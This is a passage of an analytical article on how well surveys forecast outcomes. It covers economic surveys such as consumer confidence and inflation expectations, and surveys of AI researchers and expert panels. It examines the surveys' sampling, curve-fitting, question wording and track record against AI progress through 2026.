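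The results also lend some support to the Princeton conjecture. The three series helped predict how statisticians would later revise their first figures, especially for consumer spending. But the survey still explained the professionals' errors after Barnes and Olivei accounted for those revisions.

### Surveys that come out first

A nowcast estimates the current quarter's figure before the official one is available. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, built a model that nowcasts US GDP from about 200 monthly series, broadly those that Federal Reserve staff watch. They compressed the series into two factors and updated the estimate 15 times a month, adding figures in the order they are released. This let them measure how much each release improved the estimate, given everything released before it.

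The most useful release was a group of series published around the middle of each month, nine from the Philadelphia Fed's survey of manufacturers and two on home building. The survey is the first source to cover the current month. Industrial production measures output directly, but it covers the previous month and added nothing to the releases that came before it.

Hard data were still essential. In forecasts for 1995 to 2004, the model was less accurate during the first month of a quarter than assuming constant growth. It became more accurate in the second month, when the employment report provided the first hard figures on the current quarter. Giannone and colleagues did not have the original versions of all the series, so they used figures as revised up to March 2005. That probably makes the hard data look more useful than they were at the time, because statisticians revise output and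 employment figures far more than survey answers.

An earlier version of the study, *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005), separated the value of a release's content from that of its timing. The Philadelphia surveys improved the estimates more than the employment report did. Hard data had a sizeable effect once the comparison accounted for release dates.

A simple calculation shows how much the order of release can matter. Suppose that, before any data arrive, a forecaster's typical error for this quarter's growth is 1 percentage point. A survey measures growth with a typical error of 1 point, and a hard indicator measures it with a typical error of 0.5. If these errors are independent and the forecaster uses the data optimally, the survey alone cuts the forecaster's error from 1 to 0.71. The hard indicator alone cuts it to 0.45, and adding the survey then cuts it to 0.41. The same survey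 therefore reduces the error by 0.29 points if it comes out first and by 0.04 if it comes out second. In the extreme case that Giannone and colleagues describe, two sets of series move together perfectly, and whichever comes out second does not reduce the error at all.

### Inflation, where surveys beat the models

Surveys have done better at forecasting inflation than at forecasting spending. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2006) compared 39 ways of forecasting US inflation a year ahead, using forecasts for 1985 to 2002. Some used only past inflation, others added measures of economic activity or interest rates, and the rest used surveys. The benchmark was a simple formula based on past inflation.

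For consumer price inflation, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had an error 22% lower than the benchmark's. From 1995 onward, its error was 14% lower, and the median household in the Michigan survey did equally well. A forecast that repeated last year's inflation rate was less accurate than any of the surveys, so the households were not just repeating that rate. When Ang and colleagues combined the best forecast of each type, weighted by past accuracy, the professional survey received a weight of about 0.8. For overall consumer prices, the combination was less accurate than the professional survey alone.

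The comparison was somewhat biased against the surveys. Respondents answered before the latest figures were out, while the models used figures that included statisticians' later revisions.

The contrast with consumer confidence may arise because respondents to an inflation survey give the number itself, so nobody has to estimate weights to turn their answers into a forecast. Ang and colleagues found that even correcting the surveys for past bias made the forecasts of consumer prices worse. AI Digest's survey also asks for a number, a benchmark score, so the inflation results are a closer precedent for it than the consumer confidence results.

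The surveys' advantage depends on the price index and the period. The surveys ask about consumer prices, and they were worse than the benchmark at forecasting the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which the Federal Reserve prefers. The Livingston survey, a twice-yearly poll of economists, has the longest record, and its error was 5% larger than the benchmark's from 1960 to 1985 but 21% smaller from 1986 to 2002. For forecasts after 1995, the surveys' advantage is not statistically significant once the test allows for errors in the models' estimated weights.

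Later work has mostly supported the finding. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared a wide range of methods in a 2013 review and also found that survey forecasts of inflation did better than models.

### When surveys helped

Across these studies, surveys tended to help when they came out before the hard data, when respondents knew something the data lacked, when questions were about respondents' own plans, and when relationships among the hard indicators were unstable. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

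The evidence is clearest that early publication helps, but it mainly improves estimates of the present. In Giannone and colleagues' test, neither their model nor the Survey of Professional Forecasters was more accurate than assuming constant growth for any quarter after the current one.

It is harder to show that survey respondents have private information, because their answers can also look informative when the analysis has left out a hard indicator. In Barnes and Olivei's data, households' answers about interest rates followed the real yield on five-year government bonds fairly closely until the most recent years, when yields fell and the answers barely moved. Barnes and Olivei suggest that some households could not borrow at the low rates, for instance because they owed more than their homes were worth. Those households knew this, but the bond yield did not reflect it. However, a good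 measure of the rates households pay might have shown the same thing, and Barnes and Olivei accept that better data could overturn some of their findings.

None of these studies separately tested questions about respondents' own plans, so the evidence for asking them is indirect. The 2025 gap offers some support, because people's reports on their own finances matched their spending better than their opinions of the economy did. The inflation results more firmly support a related rule, that the question should name the exact quantity to forecast. The same respondents' answers were useful for forecasting consumer prices but of little use for the price index they weren't asked about.

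As for unstable relationships, inflation and many other economic series became much steadier in the mid-1980s, around the time the Livingston survey overtook the benchmark. People may have adjusted to the change sooner than models that still gave weight to decades of older data. Ang and colleagues tested this by re-estimating the models at each date on only the latest ten years of data. The models improved, particularly for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. But the surveys still forecast consumer prices more accurately, so slow adjustment explains only part of their lead.

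The relationship between a survey and the outcome it is used to predict can also change, as the one between consumer sentiment and spending seems to have done after the pandemic. Surveys that ask respondents to forecast the outcome itself are less exposed to this problem because they don't depend on a relationship estimated from past data. The trend in AI benchmark scores also changed in 2024, when progress sped up, and a survey could have helped then if its respondents noticed the change before it showed in the trend line.

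## How are surveys of AI researchers made, and what do the answers measure?

Surveys of AI researchers ask directly for forecasts, usually as a date or a probability. The organisers then combine hundreds or thousands of answers into a single date, and the method they choose can change that date by decades.

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted result is the year by which respondents, on average, see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

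### Who answers, and who doesn't

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, which sampled people who had published in leading AI venues during the previous year. The 2022 round covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. The 2023 round added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people took part. Respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

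According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers wrote in 2023 to everyone in those venues whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and 15% responded. They announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid people to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers.

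To keep the survey short, the organisers send most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, and each of 39 narrower tasks received around 250 estimates. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so skipped questions do not explain the small numbers, contrary to what some critics thought.

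The 85% of researchers who did not respond are a bigger worry. One reader of Grace's 2024 post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the risk results. These had made headlines because the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

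AI Impacts replies that 15% is a normal response rate. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but its results imply only about 10% for surveys sent to around 20,000 people, as this one was. A normal response rate can still leave a biased sample, however. The organisers have a better argument, which is that the median for extinction was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI risk.

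Both the criticism and this reply are about risk, though, so the forecasts of dates need a separate check. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same paper. Even if half of all invitees had taken their first degree in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would bring the forecast date forward by only about a year.

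Demographic checks can't detect people who decline because of their views on AI progress. A researcher who finds talk of human-level AI silly might well ignore the invitation, and would probably have given a late date. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of non-respondents, which the organisers think unlikely. If the poll was right, if all of these people would have given late dates, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the true median would lie at about the 55th percentile of the existing answers. That shift is small, and analysts' later choices can have much larger effects.

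### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive the years and supply the probabilities. For HLMI in 2023, the median answers were:

| Years given by the respondent | Probabilities given by the respondent |
|---|---|
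| 10% chance in 5 years | Within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance in 20 years | Within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance in 50 years | Within 40 years: 50% |

Three points don't tell us what a person thinks about the years in between, so Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% today and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix the curve: one controls its shape and the other stretches it along the time axis. A computer picks the pair that makes

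(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible, where p is the probability that goes with year t in the respondent's answers and F(t) is the curve's probability for that year. For a person who gave the three answers in the left column, a gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years gives 10%, 50% and 88%, which is close to the 10%, 50% and 90% in the answers.

Many real answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Measured by squared error, this ten-point miss is small, but it reduces the chance that the event takes longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in 5,000. Replacing the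 gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the result for the whole group, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Pooling the curves

Grace and colleagues then combine the individual curves by averaging everyone's probability for each future year. Averaging the dates instead would not work, because a few answers are enormous. In 2023, respondents estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation*. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years.

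Adamczewski tried taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The median curve starts lower because a few high answers pull up the mean in the early years. It later overtakes the mean curve and is steeper, so the group looks more confident. Adamczewski is unsure which is better, and reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

The mean can also hide disagreement. Adamczewski plotted respondents' individual probabilities that machines will be able to do all occupations by 2100, and found a large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Many respondents are nearly certain and disagree with each other, but the overall average of a little under 50% makes the group look unsure.

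Adamczewski's largest change was to combine the question about tasks (HLMI) with the question about occupations, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labor, into one forecast. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight because they describe nearly the same event. The table shows the dates by which each method gives a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
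|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Nearly all of that gap comes from including the occupation answers, since Adamczewski's other changes made little difference to the 50% dates when applied to each question separately. Smaller decisions also change the dates. The published 50% date for full automation is 2116, not 2110, and the 2022 HLMI date moved from 2059 to 2060 when Grace and colleagues changed their code and cleaned the data differently.

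Adamczewski also looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for full automation. Grace, one of the organisers, had already described the headline HLMI date as "biasedly" leaving out the full automation answers in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the announcement of the previous round.

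Adamczewski suggests saying that researchers put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than quoting a single year. Even this leaves out how much they disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048.

### How the wording moves the date

In the table of median answers above, respondents asked for years gave a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years. Those asked for probabilities gave 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40. After curve fitting and pooling, the two groups put the 50% date 17 and 34 years away. Chance cannot explain this gap, because the organisers assigned people to the two versions at random and the same gap appeared in earlier rounds. It was about 20 years each time, according to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nobody knows which version is more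 accurate. Grace and colleagues give them equal weight, so the 2047 date is a compromise between two quite different answers.

The gap between tasks and occupations is much wider:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median respondent in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation a 10% chance within 50. These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too.

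Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Before the full automation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have had adoption in mind, although both questions say "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the full automation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

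The organisers also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 from the one about full automation.

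All this makes it doubtful that researchers already have a date in mind for the survey to record. Adamczewski notes that one might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". Still, a measure whose level is arbitrary can be useful if changes in it are meaningful. Economists, for example, care more about a drop in consumer confidence than about whether it stands at 90 or 110. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical since 2016, according to its page on the third round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the large drop between 2022 and 2023 deserves a closer look.

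### Thirteen years in one year

Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by one year in the previous six. The change in venues doesn't seem to explain the 13-year shift, since respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Sampling error doesn't seem to explain it either. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who named the years, and found a probability of about one in 10,000 that so large a difference would arise by chance. Even with the version of the question that produces late dates, the 2023 forecast was for HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

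Researchers had plenty of news to react to, including OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Their forecast date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier.

But the thirteen-year shift makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110, so the curve is quite flat in the middle, and a small rise in probability moves the date by many years. A straight line between those two points gives 56% for 2060. The real curve rises faster at first, so the 2023 respondents probably put the chance by 2060 at about 60%, up from 50% in the 2022 survey. A rise of ten percentage points is a reasonable response to ChatGPT.

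The nearer forecasts moved much less. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so smaller shifts are to be expected, but the average shift was smaller than for HLMI even in proportion.

An earlier survey gives another reason for caution. In 2019, a separate team surveyed AI researchers, including some who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, about the same date as in the 2016 survey. The returning respondents' combined forecast moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. The forecast date for full automation has also moved in both directions, first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

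The 2023 drop therefore probably reflected real news, exaggerated by noise in the survey. The survey may not have added anything to hard data, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their test scores were public, and a forecaster who followed benchmarks could have seen the same change without surveying 2,778 people. Economists use encompassing regressions to test whether one forecast adds information to another, but three surveys, with no outcome yet for HLMI, are far too few for that.

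### The 2024 survey

Grace ran the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts released its report in 2026. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. (AI did so in 2026.)

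In the 2023 survey, the same milestone was 27 years away, in 2050. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that researchers pushed it back by about four years during a year of rapid progress in AI. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 figure comes from the pooled curves and Todd's may not, but it shows no sign of another large move towards earlier dates.

Publication delays also matter. Consumer sentiment is useful partly because it comes out before the official statistics, but the 2024 answers took more than a year and a half to appear, and AI systems had changed a great deal by then. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to use 2047 as the latest result from a large expert survey, whose respondents had answered in October 2023. Grace and colleagues report that over roughly the same period, the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from 2039 to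 2031.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to follow opinion more closely. Each monthly round, or wave, has a theme, and recent themes include robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and AI research. The institute reports that the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, returned to timelines.

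The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions at the same time, so the institute can compare what each group expects. But someone has to decide who counts as a leading expert. AI Impacts avoids that decision by writing to every author it can find, but it hears mostly from people who have never made forecasts for a living.

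Surveying the same people again makes it easier to tell whether a change in the average answer reflects new information. The researcher surveys draw a new sample each round, so a change in their average could come from different people answering. If the same people answer twice, a change means that some of them gave a different answer, although the 2019 survey shows that this alone doesn't prove they had learned something.

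A prediction that HLMI will arrive in 2047 can't be checked for a long time, but the Forecasting Research Institute also asks many questions whose answers will be known within a few years. For example, panelists forecast the best score that any AI system would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and the institute soon had results suggesting that the forecast was far too low.

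Panelists give written reasons for their numbers, and these reasons can show whether a forecast only extends past scores or draws on something else, such as knowledge of how a laboratory trains its models. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his forecasts for it as "formal (if rushed)", which suggests that panelists give some answers without much thought.

### What a percentage referred to

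Short-term questions are easier to check, but they can still be badly worded. *Introducing LEAP*, a November 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, presented the panel's first results. The average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert put the chance of slow progress at 28%.

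A reader objected that the panelists had not given those probabilities. The question had asked them to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose an outcome can be far from the probability the expert gives that outcome. An expert who is sure that progress by 2030 will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be impressed enough to call it rapid, should answer 23%, even though their own probability of rapid progress is zero. The two numbers are certain to match only if the panel will be unanimous. In that case, an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress expects everyone to vote for it if it happens and nobody to vote for it otherwise, so the expected share is also 23%.

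The institute accepted the objection and revised both the report and the post. The original wording was understandable, since "rapid progress" has no official measure and somebody has to judge whether it happened. The panel's question about AGI relies on a vote for the same reason, so an expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, but that half of the panel will not accept this until 2043, should answer 2043.

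## How accurate have survey forecasts of AI been?

Enough time has passed to score some of these surveys. Forecasters can get the *level* of progress wrong by expecting AI in general to improve faster or slower than it does. They can also get the *order* wrong, for example by expecting robots to fold laundry before programs can prove new theorems. Moving every forecast date in the same direction can correct an error of level but not an error of order.

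### The 2016 survey after six years

In 2016, Grace asked researchers how long it would take before each of 32 milestones had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to try. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a feasible task could still take a laboratory up to a year, Levermore used the chances that the researchers had given for the first five and a half years.

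The researchers predicted about the right number of milestones. The chances they gave add up to roughly 9, and Levermore judged that AI had met 10, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have raised it to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29.

The score of 0.21 is less good than it sounds, though, because giving all 32 milestones the same 29% chance, which also adds up to about 9, would have scored 0.22. To see whether the researchers knew which milestones were closer, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, much worse than 0.21. But that was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles under the same scoring rule. About one shuffle in nine does as well as the real forecasts.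 The researchers probably had some idea which milestones were closer, but 32 milestones are too few to be sure.

Six milestones that AI met account for about 70% of the penalty: making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing good Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining its own play in a game. The researchers had given each a chance of only about 15% to 25%, which Levermore rounded down to 10%. Drawing straight lines between the researchers' three dates instead gives these milestones higher chances but almost the same overall score, because it also raises the chances of things that didn't happen. The researchers gave at least even odds to winning at StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry, and AI had done none of these by 2023.

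Text and code milestones came sooner than the researchers expected, while games and robotics milestones came later. That may be why people who looked back at the same period reached opposite conclusions. Alexander reviewed all 32 milestones and thought the experts had been "just right" overall, while Planned Obsolescence argued that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

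### The same list in December 2026

More than ten years have passed since the survey. This table shows, for each of seven milestones, the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it and roughly when AI did.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | By February 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
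| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets high marks | 2023 | 2022 or soon after |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | By 2026 |
| Think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2026, at least for the proving |

Adding the essay, Putnam and theorem-proving milestones raises Levermore's count of milestones met from 10 to 13. Eight of the remaining milestones involve translation, speech, image labelling or songwriting. Current systems can probably do most of those eight, so a generous judge might count 18 to 20 in total. The researchers' answers in the 2016 survey add up to about 18 for the first ten years, so their forecast of the total number still looks respectable.

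The order in which researchers expected AI to reach milestones looks much less accurate than it did in 2023. The median researcher expected AI to win at Angry Birds 46 years before it could produce top theorems. AI was proving major theorems 40 years before the date researchers had forecast. They hadn't ruled this out, since they gave the theorem milestone a 10% chance within ten years, but they gave the Putnam less than 10%. Both misses reflect one mistake about mathematics, so they shouldn't count as independent failures.

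### A tournament with prize money

In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, which offered prizes for accuracy. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in parts of machine learning, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies.

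Metaculus forecasts are full probability curves, so the analysis could check where the true value fell on each one. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should fall in the top tenth of their curves a tenth of the time, and equally often in each of the other tenths. If it repeatedly falls near the top, they have underestimated.

The forecasts showed no sign of bias when averaged over all the questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the 2016 survey. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic figures, though that could be chance.

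The overestimate of computing power is weak evidence that human forecasts of inputs are unreliable. One measure tracked the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon afterwards.

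The tournament's forecasts weren't very accurate either. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where higher is better and spreading one's probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. About 70% of them scored above 0. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Forecasters averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions from an earlier set about AI, answered on Metaculus in 2019 and 2020, so AI questions aren't always this hard. When the tournament's forecasts were too high, they tended to be far too high, with the truth falling below their 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

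The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a separate contest on benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, which had similar results. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and that true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most.

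### The survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results a year later:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
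| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were good overall. Two of the five were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents also put the four tests with percentage scores in nearly the right order, but that shows little skill, because the starting scores were already in that order.

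The FrontierMath result makes the survey look more accurate than it was. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the new score already exceeded the median forecast of everyone who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents had seen the jump and forecast higher scores. If the survey had closed before the announcement, the median would have been at least 16 points too low.

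Out-of-date information may also explain part of the Cybench miss. The survey materials gave the best score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that OpenAI's o1 model had already scored 45% in a US government test. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, the median forecast would have been 72%, and the miss would have been 10 points instead of 20.

The RE-Bench forecast could be less accurate than it appears. The result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better.

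Outside the benchmarks, the respondents did worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was also out of date. It was $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, when the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

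The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had planned to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question, the score is 0.14, so with this few questions, one decision about what counts as "yes" can change how accurate the forecasts appear.

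The respondents expected faster progress than typical researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while researchers' median forecast in 2023 was 2047. This gave the respondents an advantage in a year when progress was fast, so the results don't show how accurate the average conference author would have been.

### The expert panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes a wider range of experts, and its early benchmark forecasts were much too low. The median expert did not expect a score of 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had reached that score, five years early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

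The benchmark is small, however. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems, so 33% means five. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem and had solved three in total, two fewer than GPT-5.2. The median expert was still badly wrong about the score, but the jump in ability was smaller than the rise from 7% to 33% makes it look.

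Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents were far more accurate, even though they answered months before the panel and had less information. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which matched the actual score.

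The panel's forecasts of AI revenue and workplace use were also too low. Its superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

A median forecast can be wrong even when some panelists are right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 60% for LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. A single benchmark can't show whether they are better forecasters or were simply bullish about everything.

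### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The largest miss so far is the forecast of when AI would solve a leading open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. In Grace's survey of December 2024, researchers gave a median date of about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

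Then, on 20 November, 28 years before the researchers' median date, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

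Panelists who answered less than a year after those researchers were more accurate, but still far off. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to the panel's own report, LEAP (2025). The median expert saw a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a 50% chance by about 2037. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030. Part of the gap between 2037 and 2054 may exist because the panel's question also counted substantial help.

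Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, was more optimistic and gave 40% for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says his main reason was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. That pointed to mid-2026, only a few months before the result from OpenAI, a rival company. Mayland was surprised that other panelists hadn't given the remark more weight.

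The panel's numbers were also low because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the one problem already solved, the Poincaré conjecture, the process took seven years. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, and that forecast will probably score well even though AI solved the problems in 2026.

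The result of the 2030 question could also depend on when the Clay Institute accepts a solution. Alpöge released computer code but no conventional paper, and the two-year wait starts only with publication. If the institute accepts one of the solutions in time, the experts' 20% forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.64. If it doesn't, the penalty will be 0.04 and the forecast will look excellent. Grace's question is about feasibility, so it avoids this problem.

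Todd, usually more optimistic than other panelists, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, having expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people shared that view, and no benchmark score could have settled it in advance. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

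### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

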